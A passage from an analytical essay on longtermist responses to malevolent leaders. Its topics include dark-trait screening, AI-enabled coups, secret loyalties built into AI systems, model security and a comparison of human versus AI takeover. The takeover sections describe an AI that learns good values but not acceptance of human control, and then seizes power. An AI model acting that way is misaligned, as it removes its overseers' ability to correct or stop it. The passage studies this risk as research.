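The top and bottom rows use the earlier estimates of psychopathy, for certain professional groups and for adults in general by the strictest measure. The 3 per cent row matches a figure from *What is malevolence?*. About that share of people who take the dark factor survey online score at least as high as someone who agrees with every dark statement in it.

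A flag is best used as a reason to investigate further. If investigators gave the 135 flagged people a second, equally accurate check, about 42 would remain flagged, and 32 of those, or 77 per cent, would be true cases. The second check would also miss eight more true cases, bringing the total missed to 18. These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because someone charming enough to pass one may well pass both.

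An employer with plenty of good applicants might hire only from the 865. This is unfair to the 95 harmless people it turns away, though perhaps tolerable if the job is control of a country's autonomous weapons and they can easily find other work. The test would still help if malevolent people were better at competing. Suppose each is five times as likely as anyone else to get the top job. The test would then reduce the chance that a malevolent person gets it from 21 per cent to 5.5 per cent.

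Real tests are much less accurate than this. If a test correlated with the trait at 0.40, the best figure in the Spanish study, and flagged the same number of people, it would catch about 19 of the 50 (assuming both scores follow a bell curve). At 0.19, the figure for psychopathy, it would catch about 12. Picking 135 people at random would catch about seven.

### Who would run the tests?

Althaus and Baumann fear that a government that controlled the test could use it to brand its opponents as psychopaths. Soviet psychiatrists did something similar when they diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and locked them up. A malevolent ruler would have a strong reason to take over the screening board early. The damage would be greatest if the public trusted the test, as Althaus and Baumann want it to.

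They also worry that such tests might discriminate against people for traits they can't change, and that employers might start testing everybody's personality. But they point out that existing selection procedures already favour partly innate traits such as intelligence.

It is unclear whether a test for malevolence would have changed anything in the cases that matter most, since plenty of Germans thought Hitler was dangerous before he became chancellor. Althaus and Baumann answer that private suspicion isn't enough, because people could dismiss an accusation as slander and the accuser risked reprisals. A test that everyone trusted would have given people the same evidence at the same time, and let them know that others had it too. But this works only if voters object to what they learn. A party that wants a strongman might prefer a candidate because of a bad result, and Althaus and Baumann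 admit the "frightening possibility" that some voters want a leader who is at least moderately malevolent.

The test would help even if only a few companies or government departments used it for their most sensitive posts, which are easier to reach than the presidency.

### People whose judgement guides powerful AI

Some of those posts may be in AI development. In several proposals for making AI safe, a person or group judges what the system does, and developers use that feedback to train increasingly capable versions. If a jury or a parliament had this role, Althaus and Baumann would want to screen its members, because the members' values might shape systems that later have enormous influence.

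*What is malevolence?* asks whether dark traits also matter in the people who rate the answers of today's chatbots. With thousands of raters, one sadist probably makes little difference. The people who write the raters' instructions or decide whom the finished system will obey matter much more, and there are few enough of them to investigate thoroughly.

Althaus and Baumann make the same argument about whole brain emulation, a hypothetical technology for scanning a brain and running a copy on a computer. If a company scanned ten people and ran a million copies of each, and one of the ten was malevolent, that person's copies would make up a tenth of the new population. Thoroughly vetting ten people is manageable, though competition among the copies could still favour ruthless ones later.

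Keeping malevolent people away from AI training wouldn't guarantee a benevolent AI either. Sadism and psychopathy evolved in some humans, presumably because they were sometimes useful, and training AI systems to compete with one another might produce similar traits. Althaus and Baumann recommend training environments that reward cooperation.

### Selection against dark traits

Althaus and Baumann's most controversial proposal is that if genetic enhancement of embryos happens anyway, it would be important to select against malevolent traits. They don't argue for enhancement as such. In several Western countries, 2 to 8 per cent of babies are conceived by in vitro fertilisation, and parents can already choose among embryos. Later technologies might let scientists breed several generations of embryos in a laboratory or build a whole genome from scratch. Althaus and Baumann think selecting against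 malevolence would be especially important in people being enhanced for extraordinary intelligence, because they might end up in very powerful positions, and brilliant sadists would "pose risks that outweigh any plausible benefits".

The proposal is to discard only embryos with an extremely high genetic score for dark traits, say above the 99th percentile. The effect on the general population would probably be small. If a genetic score explained 5 per cent of the variation in a trait, discarding the top 1 per cent of embryos by score would prevent the births of only about 4 per cent of the people who would otherwise be in the top 1 per cent for the trait. A score that explained 30 per cent would prevent about 15 per cent. Both figures assume that scores and traits follow bell curves and that every parent takes part. Studies of the genetics of personality are still weak even with very large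 samples, so the proposal makes more sense for a small group of highly enhanced people than for everyone.

For now, the dangers of genetic selection against malevolent traits are much larger than the likely benefits. People have committed atrocities in the hope of breeding better human beings. A government might select against rebelliousness, calling it "antisocial tendencies", to produce subjects who would never resist. Bryan Caplan reflects this worry in his estimates of the risk of world totalitarianism. Too little of a dark trait might also be harmful, because very trusting people are easy to exploit and some Machiavellianism may help a politician do good.

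Althaus and Baumann conclude that public campaigning for such selection would be premature. They would rather fund research on the genetics of dark traits and on how to avoid the dangers. They also suggest that genetic testing companies could offer customers dark trait questionnaires and that sperm banks could screen donors. Both ideas depend on self-report, and a donor who wants the fee has an incentive to lie, just as a candidate for office does, though much less is at stake.

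### Political measures

Althaus and Baumann would like a strong norm against choosing highly malevolent leaders, even when a ruthless one might serve the interests of a company or country. They think people should know that dangerous psychopaths aren't always impulsive criminals like the ones in films. *What is malevolence?* suggests teaching people to recognise dark traits but warns against demonising those who have them. If calling someone malevolent is a permanent judgement on his character, people will hesitate to raise the possibility. They might find it easier to say there is a 30 per cent chance that he is malevolent and act accordingly.

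The same article proposes more investigative journalism about people who may soon gain a lot of power, as well as prizes and legal funds for whistleblowers. These measures have the advantage of relying on evidence of conduct, but they can encourage false accusations, so somebody has to check the claims before acting on them.

Other proposals would change the competition for power. Revolutions favour people who are willing to betray and kill, so political stability should help, as should democracy and electoral rules that reward compromise. Althaus and Baumann also mention choosing officials by lottery, which would make them, on average, as malevolent as the population. On the numbers used above, each official would have a one in twenty chance of being malevolent. That is a high risk for an all-powerful ruler, but an assembly of 500 would have about 25 malevolent members, and the others could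 outvote them.

They also suggest electing more women, because highly elevated dark traits are significantly more common among men. This may help a little, but women who win a ruthless contest may not be typical of women in general. It would be better to make the contest less ruthless.

### Limits on any ruler

Screening will let some malevolent people through, and decades in office may corrupt people who passed it honestly. Term limits, independent courts and elections work without anyone knowing a ruler's true character. Althaus and Baumann accept that people may already have found many of the best political measures, including the separation of powers.

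AI could weaken those measures without anybody abolishing them. For example, a president's AI systems might draft a thousand legally watertight orders a week, while the legislature has forty human staff to read them. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI and building tools that help people understand what is going on. She warns that power might become concentrated gradually as well as through a coup, in which case rules that only forbid coups wouldn't be enough.

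*AI-enabled coups*, a report she wrote with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, covers overt and secret loyalties in AI systems and the danger that a few people could have exclusive access to AI with the skills a coup requires. It recommends that AI developers enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several parties. It also recommends that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

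A less obvious drawback of buying from several providers is that it raises the chance that at least part of the army is compromised. Suppose each provider has a 5 per cent chance of having built in a secret loyalty. With one provider, the whole army has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised. With three independent providers, the chance that all of them are compromised falls to about 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is rises to 14 per cent. The policy therefore works only if no single provider supplies enough of the army to win on its own.

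For the armed forces, 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends AI that won't take part in coups, principles against attacking civilians and several independent authorisations for extreme actions. If three officials had to approve an attack on a parliament, and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all three agreed would be one in a thousand. It would be much higher if the president had appointed all three for their loyalty.

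### AI that refuses, and keeping it secure

Human soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders. Replacing them with AI could remove that safeguard unless the AI would refuse too. Developers have begun to write such refusals into their rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids them to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Under it, they should also refuse if Anthropic itself asks for help concentrating power illegitimately. But the constitution covers only the company's mainline, general-access models, and a military system might operate under different rules.

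The AI would also have to recognise when a use of power is illegitimate. A president who suspends an election during a war may be following the constitution or staging a coup, and the president and the opposition may both claim to be defending the law. An AI that refused orders too readily could leave a legitimate government unable to defend itself against a real coup, while one that accepted any official-looking order would not stop a president who had captured the courts.

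None of this helps if somebody steals the model and retrains it to obey. Developers therefore have to protect it from hackers and from their own employees, who might take a bribe or want power themselves. They can restrict access, check the backgrounds of people who have it and require more than one person to approve an important change. Screening and limits on power support each other here. Sharing advanced systems with several parties, however, makes theft more likely if each party holds its own copy. Letting them use the model without downloading it would reduce that risk, but they would then depend on the developer to keep the service running.

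The law has only begun to deal with these dangers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and protects employees who report catastrophic risks. It defines those risks mainly by deaths, injuries and financial damage, so a bloodless seizure of power probably wouldn't count. The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, the kind a coup would most likely need.

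Powerful people may remove a safeguard when it gets in their way, as 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out. Safeguards therefore have to be in place early, and other people must be able to notice when one is removed.

### Who works on this?

Very few people work on malevolence itself. *What is malevolence?* reports that almost no published studies were known to examine dark traits from a longtermist perspective. The Center on Long-Term Risk funded Althaus's part of the 2020 article. Work on the AI side has grown faster. Davidson, introduced in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) as a senior research fellow at Forethought, now works on coups as well as on how quickly AI might take off. Hadshar's announcement, *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, describes her profile as one of the only write-ups of the overall risk.

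On its page *risks from malevolent actors*, 80,000 Hours rates the problem "sometimes recommended", which means that the work could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future but offers fewer good opportunities than the top problems. This is more specific than the "potential highest priority area" that the wiki entry reports. 80,000 Hours gives stable totalitarianism the same rating. It ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing issues, but thinks most people should bear the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly, because the field is young and bad plans could backfire.

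### Is the work crowded or hopeless?

Parents, schools and religions have tried to make people less cruel for thousands of years, and NATO countries spent almost $1.2 trillion on their armed forces in 2023, partly to deter dictators. If even a small part of that money is well spent, a few more researchers may make little difference. 80,000 Hours replies that hardly any of these institutions are thinking about a technological breakthrough that makes tyranny permanent. It doesn't know of anybody who works only on stable totalitarianism, and it estimates that between $10 million and $100 million a year is spent on somewhat related problems, such as democratic backsliding. Althaus and Baumann similarly argue that their proposals are more targeted than parenting or general moral education.

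This reply works better for some measures than for others. Hardly anyone audits AI systems for secret loyalties to prevent coups, whereas many organisations already promote democracy. Companies also have good commercial reasons to protect their models from theft, so ordinary security work might stop many malevolent people without anyone thinking about malevolence. Still, it would be surprising if the best ways to stop tyrants were all things people already do for other reasons.

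The doubts about tractability are more serious. War, resistance and failed successions brought down earlier totalitarian regimes, and most people can't safely influence any of these. 80,000 Hours answers that they can pursue more modest goals, such as helping to write rules for military AI or designing international institutions that are hard to capture. It also mentions developing technology that protects individuals more than it helps attackers, which the programmer Vitalik Buterin calls defensive accelerationism. But many such tools can serve either side. Encryption, for example, hides criminals as well as dissidents.

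The record of tests for malevolence since 2020 is discouraging. The latest attempt relies on five questions in a game and hasn't been shown to resist a determined liar. The people who would have to agree to the tests also have the most to lose from them. It could still be worth spending a few million dollars to find out whether a much better test is possible, because so little serious work has gone into the question. But measures that limit every ruler can be pursued without waiting for the answer, and how they can fail is better understood.

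### What each camp has reason to support

Secure AI models, audits for secret loyalties, independent authorisations and separated powers should appeal to both camps, because they obstruct cruel, fanatical and merely ambitious people alike. Classical utilitarians have a further reason to support the measures that let a society correct its mistakes, since even a kind ruler with permanent power could lose most of the future's value.

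Tests for sadism are worth relatively more to suffering-focused longtermists than to classical utilitarians. A screening board could keep out every sadist but let in a mild autocrat. On the previous section's invented numbers, this would achieve nearly everything wanted by someone who gives suffering fifty times the weight of happiness, but less than half of what a classical utilitarian wanted. Both groups have reason to vet the people who decide what a powerful AI will value, and suffering-focused longtermists would care most about the few candidates who might enjoy cruelty.

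Both camps should also support sharing control of advanced AI, provided that this doesn't give dangerous systems to more malevolent people. Because rivals with powerful AI may threaten one another with suffering, suffering-focused longtermists in particular would want the sharing to come with agreements against such threats. Neither camp has reason to support genetic selection by a government that might breed for obedience, since docile subjects couldn't remove a cruel ruler or correct a kind one's mistakes.

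## Choices that could divide the two camps, and other aims they share

Preventing tyranny can make it harder to prevent extinction, AI takeover or war. Two longtermists who both rank a cruel permanent dictatorship as the worst outcome may then make opposite choices, because they disagree about how bad these other outcomes are.

### Surveillance and world government

In his vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. One day we may draw a black ball, a technology that will devastate civilisation unless governments become far better at policing their citizens and cooperating with each other. One of his examples is a city-destroying bomb that anyone could build from glass, metal and batteries.

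Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to use such a bomb, whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each could destroy one city, 80 cities would be lost even if police stopped 99 per cent of them, so police would have to stop almost everyone. Bostrom imagines everybody wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while software flags suspicious activity for officers to check. At about $140 a person each year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Some governments might refuse to take part, and a global institution would have to compel them.

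Bostrom doesn't say we should build all this. He accepts that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a bad ideology might take permanent control of a world government. But he also warns against waiting until the danger is obvious, because a surveillance system takes years to build and the warning might come only days or hours before the attack.

Caplan thinks world government may be worse than the problems it is meant to solve. In a post for Econlib (2005), he wrote that politically "the great danger is movement in the direction of world government". His chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic describes how this could happen peacefully. Countries sign an environmental treaty, create an agency to enforce it and put economic pressure on those that stay out. Because environmental policy affects so much of the economy, the agency ends up running a good deal of its members' domestic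 policy. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect us from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that if a democratic world government later turned totalitarian, there would be no free countries left to act as a safety valve.

Caplan admits that a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed, but he thinks people exaggerate doomsday threats. He points out that many countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century gradually became rich, while countries that waged "total war" on it often starved. This comparison isn't very reassuring about an engineered plague, because extinction can't be reversed the way a bad poverty policy can. Some protection is also harmless to liberty. A reader of Econlib (2008) remarked that asteroid watchers were asking for only a few tens of millions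 of dollars for telescopes and computers.

The two camps would accept very different increases in the risk of dictatorship to reduce the risk of extinction. On the invented numbers used earlier, losing the free future to a cruel dictatorship is about one and a half times as bad as losing it to extinction for a classical utilitarian, and about 51 times as bad for someone with a k of 50. Suppose a global institution would add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of such a dictatorship. The classical utilitarian should accept it if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.15 points. The person with a k of 50 would need a cut of more than 5.1 points, which is impossible if the whole risk of extinction is only 3 per cent.

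But the institution would do more than prevent extinction. A world in which people kept blowing up cities would be miserable, and frightened people might give absolute power to anyone who promised to stop it. Bostrom argues that a careful surveillance project that starts in calm times might even reduce the risk of totalitarianism, by making a more reckless one unnecessary in a crisis. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that empowering a global government would probably increase existential risk overall. Both camps have reason to support the institution if Bostrom is right, and to oppose it if the paper is.

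The disagreement about world government is mostly about facts, and there has never been a world government to observe. 80,000 Hours says it isn't sure how to balance the need for strong international institutions against the danger that a tyrant could capture them.

Narrower measures avoid much of the problem. Governments could track dangerous biological materials, check the backgrounds of people who work with them and make suppliers identify their customers. Bostrom also discusses surveillance systems that work only if several independent parties give permission. These measures fit better with Caplan's advice to combine "freedom for individuals" with "heavy scrutiny for government". They would protect us against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a while, but neither camp has much reason to object to them.

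### A cruel human or a misaligned AI

If researchers learn to make AI that reliably does what its controllers want, AI will be less likely to seize power for itself but more useful to a dictator. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that the worst futures may come from fanatics misusing intent-aligned AI rather than from misaligned AI.

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares AI seizing power with a person or small group using AI to seize it. Davidson calls the piece a rough research note and leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad.

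Davidson first compares the average human with the average AI. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish and cruel, whereas developers can try to reward an AI only for behaving well, and can monitor its actions and even its thoughts. The models of early 2025 seemed to him humble, cooperative and kind. But an AI that seizes power isn't an average AI, because its training has failed in at least one important way. He thinks the failure might be limited. Developers want an AI to have good values and to accept human control, and it might learn the values without accepting the control.

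Davidson expects a person who seizes control of the world to be more likely than most people to have dark triad traits. Such a person might also torture people out of sadism or revenge, which an AI with alien goals would have no reason to do. But many people with dark traits behave badly to get something, and a secure world ruler would already have most of what he wanted.

Davidson's biggest doubt about his conclusion is how developers will train future AI. They may put much less effort into rewarding kindness and much more into automated tasks such as programming, which reward an AI for finishing the job. An AI trained this way might fill the universe with something of no value to anybody.

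In the LessWrong comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader thought the argument was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, because the harder alignment is, the worse the values of an AI that takes over are likely to be. Another argued that an AI is much more likely than a human to kill everyone, since hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out, and most of what people want, even seeing everyone cower in fear, requires other people. A third reader doubted this, because an all-powerful Hitler might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity, and a future dictator might find AI companions more satisfying than human ones.

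The second reader answered that as long as some people survive, the world might one day get better. A classical longtermist would value that chance highly, but someone who expects the survivors to be tortured for centuries first would value it much less. Another participant said that extinction could be preferable to rule by people willing to inflict severe suffering.

The invented numbers show how far apart the two camps could be. Suppose a human who seizes power creates the cruel dictatorship with probability c and the comfortable autocracy otherwise, while an AI that seizes power kills everyone painlessly, which scores zero. Human takeover is better than AI takeover if

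99(1 − c) − 490c > 0 on the classical score, and 50(1 − c) − 24,990c > 0 with a k of 50.

The classical utilitarian should prefer the human unless the chance of cruelty is above 17 per cent. With a k of 50, the limit is 0.2 per cent. The table repeats the calculation with an AI that causes 25 units of suffering and no happiness, and with human control that leads to the free future unless a cruel ruler takes over.

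| Human control leads to this, unless a cruel dictatorship results | AI takeover leads to this | Highest acceptable chance of cruelty, classical | Highest acceptable chance of cruelty, k of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable autocracy | Painless extinction | 17% | 0.2% |
| Comfortable autocracy | 25 units of suffering | 21% | 5.2% |
| Free future | Painless extinction | 67% | 2.0% |
| Free future | 25 units of suffering | 69% | 6.9% |

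Davidson's question concerns the top two rows. For someone deciding whether to work on alignment, the relevant rows are the bottom two, because aligned AI might remain under the control of a democracy or of many different people. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader made a similar point, and another added that one person's research matters mainly when alignment narrowly succeeds or fails.

A classical longtermist should almost certainly want alignment to succeed. Even if a misaligned AI left people alive, Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that they would lose their power and that the future would probably be much less good. A suffering-focused longtermist's view of alignment depends heavily on what a misaligned AI would do. It might run painful simulations or build suffering workers, and one of the LessWrong readers thought that a partly aligned AI could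 be worse than a completely alien one. Both camps want alignment work if a misaligned AI would cause a lot of suffering. But if it would leave the universe empty and painless, even a small chance of a sadist gaining control could make someone with a k of 50 oppose that work.

The two camps can agree on some measures without settling this. Better security around AI models makes it harder for a dictator to steal one and reduces the risk of AI takeover, as a LessWrong reader noted. Davidson suggests that developers could train a programming AI in a simulated company, with colleagues and customers, and sometimes judge whether it was helpful, harmless and honest. This training might make the AI less likely to seize power and less harmful if it did.

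### Fighting a tyranny or tolerating it

Imagine that a cruel regime has a permanent hold on part of the world. Its neighbours could try to free its subjects by force, but the ruler might win, or the war might kill everyone. Let s be the regime's share of the world's resources, d the chance that war gives the ruler all of them, and e the chance that war causes extinction. If the war otherwise frees everybody, fighting is better than tolerating the regime when

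d + me < s.

Here m measures how bad extinction is compared with a cruel global dictatorship. With the invented numbers, m is about 0.67 for a classical utilitarian and 0.02 for someone with a k of 50.

Suppose the regime holds 5 per cent of all resources, and war carries a 1 per cent chance of total defeat and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. For the classical utilitarian, the left side is 7.7 per cent, so she should tolerate the regime. With a k of 50 it is 1.2 per cent, so the suffering-focused longtermist should fight, even though most people would find it appalling to accept a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies.

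But if the chance of total defeat is 6 per cent, neither camp should fight, because they would be risking the whole world to free part of it. The probability of losing therefore matters a great deal to both camps, and they may well agree once they have a realistic estimate of it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives reasons to expect such wars to go badly. Fanatics may overestimate their own strength and even welcome the fighting. A cruel ruler about to lose might also carry out his threats against his prisoners.

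Waiting was a good policy towards the Soviet Union, which collapsed without a Western invasion. If Western governments had fought a nuclear war in 1962 to free the Soviet people, they would have killed many of the people they meant to free. But if a ruler can use AI to keep the regime's goals the same forever, waiting may only give him time to arm. It would be much safer to resist while he still needed human soldiers.

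80,000 Hours suggests that people might work on stable totalitarianism partly to make sure other countries resist it. It also warns that military spending can drive arms races and increase international tension. A classical longtermist would worry that such a race could lead to extinction or the collapse of civilisation, while a suffering-focused longtermist would worry more about the hatred and threats that come with the race.

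Althaus and his co-authors recommend strengthening liberal democracies but also want to foster international cooperation. They say that many fanatics are capable of reform and that we shouldn't demonise them as irredeemably evil. This is good reason to be suspicious of anybody who proposes a crusade against fanaticism. A crusader who is certain he's right, considers the enemy beyond saving and will accept any number of deaths meets all three parts of their definition of a fanatic.

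The neighbours also have options between war and doing nothing. They can deter the regime from expanding, deny it the most advanced AI and computer chips, and take in anyone who escapes. They might offer the ruler trade or recognition if he lets inspectors into his prisons. If the inspections worked, a deal that ended the torture but left him in power would satisfy a suffering-focused longtermist almost completely. A classical longtermist would still want an agreement that gave his subjects some chance of governing themselves later.

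### Cooperation despite the differences

The two camps could settle many of these disagreements by bargaining. Vinding (2020) argues in *Why altruists should be cooperative* that competing groups may each be able to achieve 80 per cent of their aims by compromising, whereas they would achieve far less by fighting for everything.

For example, a classical funder is choosing between food stockpiles that would help humanity survive a disaster, which she values at 10, and better security for AI models, which she values at 9. A suffering-focused funder values the stockpiles at 0 and the security at 50. If she chooses security, he offers to pay for disease monitoring, which she values at 3, by giving up a project he values at 5. If she accepts, she gets 12 instead of 10, and his net gain is 45.

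The most sensitive subject is human survival. Someone who expects the future to contain more suffering than its happiness can outweigh might obstruct work against extinction, or even try to cause it. Baumann says in a footnote that he doesn't consider efforts to avert extinction "uncooperative", because many value systems share an interest in survival. By the same reasoning, working against survival would be about as uncooperative as possible.

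Vinding's arguments in this essay also apply to extinction, though he doesn't discuss it. He points out that everyone can agree the worst s-risks are worth avoiding, and that most people would help to prevent intense suffering if they had to give up very little. A movement that threatened their lives would lose all that support. Vinding also warns that needlessly hostile altruists may invite revenge against their own values. And if an attempt to end humanity failed, as it probably would, the survivors would be frightened, angry and more willing to accept a strongman.

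These reasons mostly concern consequences, so they wouldn't restrain a pure negative utilitarian who was certain that the attempt would succeed. But nobody could justifiably be that certain, and most suffering-focused views give weight to things besides suffering. Many people who hold these views would refuse to kill anyone because of a calculation about the far future.

Cooperation also requires something from classical longtermists. In return for help in ensuring that humanity survives, they can put some effort into ensuring that the surviving civilisation doesn't contain torture states. This is a small sacrifice, since they want to prevent such states anyway.

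Vinding recognises that it may be right to stop cooperating with aggressive people, and that altruists can become too accommodating because they dislike confrontation. Suffering-focused longtermists can work with people who think a larger future is always better without pretending to agree.

### Is tyranny the clearest shared concern?

The two camps would put different amounts of effort into preventing tyranny, and they may disagree completely about a mild but permanent regime. Some of the other aims Baumann lists might therefore be more clearly shared.

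One shared aim is to improve people's values. Baumann thinks longtermists largely agree that we should be impartially altruistic, that the well-being of all sentient beings matters, including animals and possibly artificial minds, and that we should consider future individuals. These ideas are uncommon outside the movement, so the two camps have plenty of work to do together in spreading them. They would disagree about what to teach next. A classical longtermist might want people to see the creation of happy lives as a great good, while a suffering-focused longtermist might fear that this view would encourage people to expand without worrying enough about the victims. Baumann sets aside whether moral campaigning works, though the answer affects how important it is on either view.

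Baumann also thinks both camps want more foresight and prudence. They want careful moral reflection to guide the future, rather than economic forces or blind competition, and they want people to examine dangerous technologies before developing them. His main example is AI safety, and he mentions hasty space settlement as another possible danger. This agreement may not outlast the period of reflection. Once people know how to settle space safely, a classical longtermist would want them to go, while a strict negative utilitarian would still prefer the galaxies to stay empty. Prudence is also a vague aim. Someone who wants to pause AI development and someone who wants a responsible company to stay ahead may both believe they are being prudent.

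Classical longtermists have no doubt that preventing misaligned AI is good. Suffering-focused longtermists have to ask what the misaligned AI would do, and who would control an aligned AI in its place. The two camps can still support much of the same practical work, but they agree less on whether misaligned AI is a bad outcome than on whether a cruel dictatorship is.

Avoiding war between great powers is the strongest rival to preventing permanent tyranny as a shared aim. Baumann calls destructive large-scale conflict a serious danger "from any plausible longtermist perspective". Such conflict makes extinction and the collapse of civilisation more likely, which matters most to classical longtermists, and is also a key risk factor for s-risks. Vinding gives some reasons why it matters so much to the suffering-focused side. He thinks the most worrying s-risks may be agential, that most of these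 probably result from conflict or animosity, and that hatred and a desire for retribution may be among the main things that make them worse.

Preventing great-power war is in some respects a better shared aim than preventing permanent tyranny. A suffering-focused longtermist might decide that permanent autocracy isn't so bad if the dictator is kind, but a war between nuclear powers has no benign form. We also know more about what causes great-power wars, because they have happened many times and permanent tyranny never has. Governments already use arms control, emergency hotlines and diplomacy to prevent them. People disagree about whether a larger army deters an attack or provokes one, but they disagree within each camp as much as between the two.

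War is less clearly the worst outcome, though. Countries have recovered from terrible wars, and a war that ended in a free and peaceful world might do little damage to the distant future. Longtermists fear war mainly because it could lead to extinction, lasting hatred or victory for a tyrant. A cruel permanent dictatorship would be a disaster in itself and would rule out recovery, so it is more plausibly the outcome that both camps most clearly want to avoid. But if they had to choose one project to fund together, they might find it easier to agree on preventing a great-power war.
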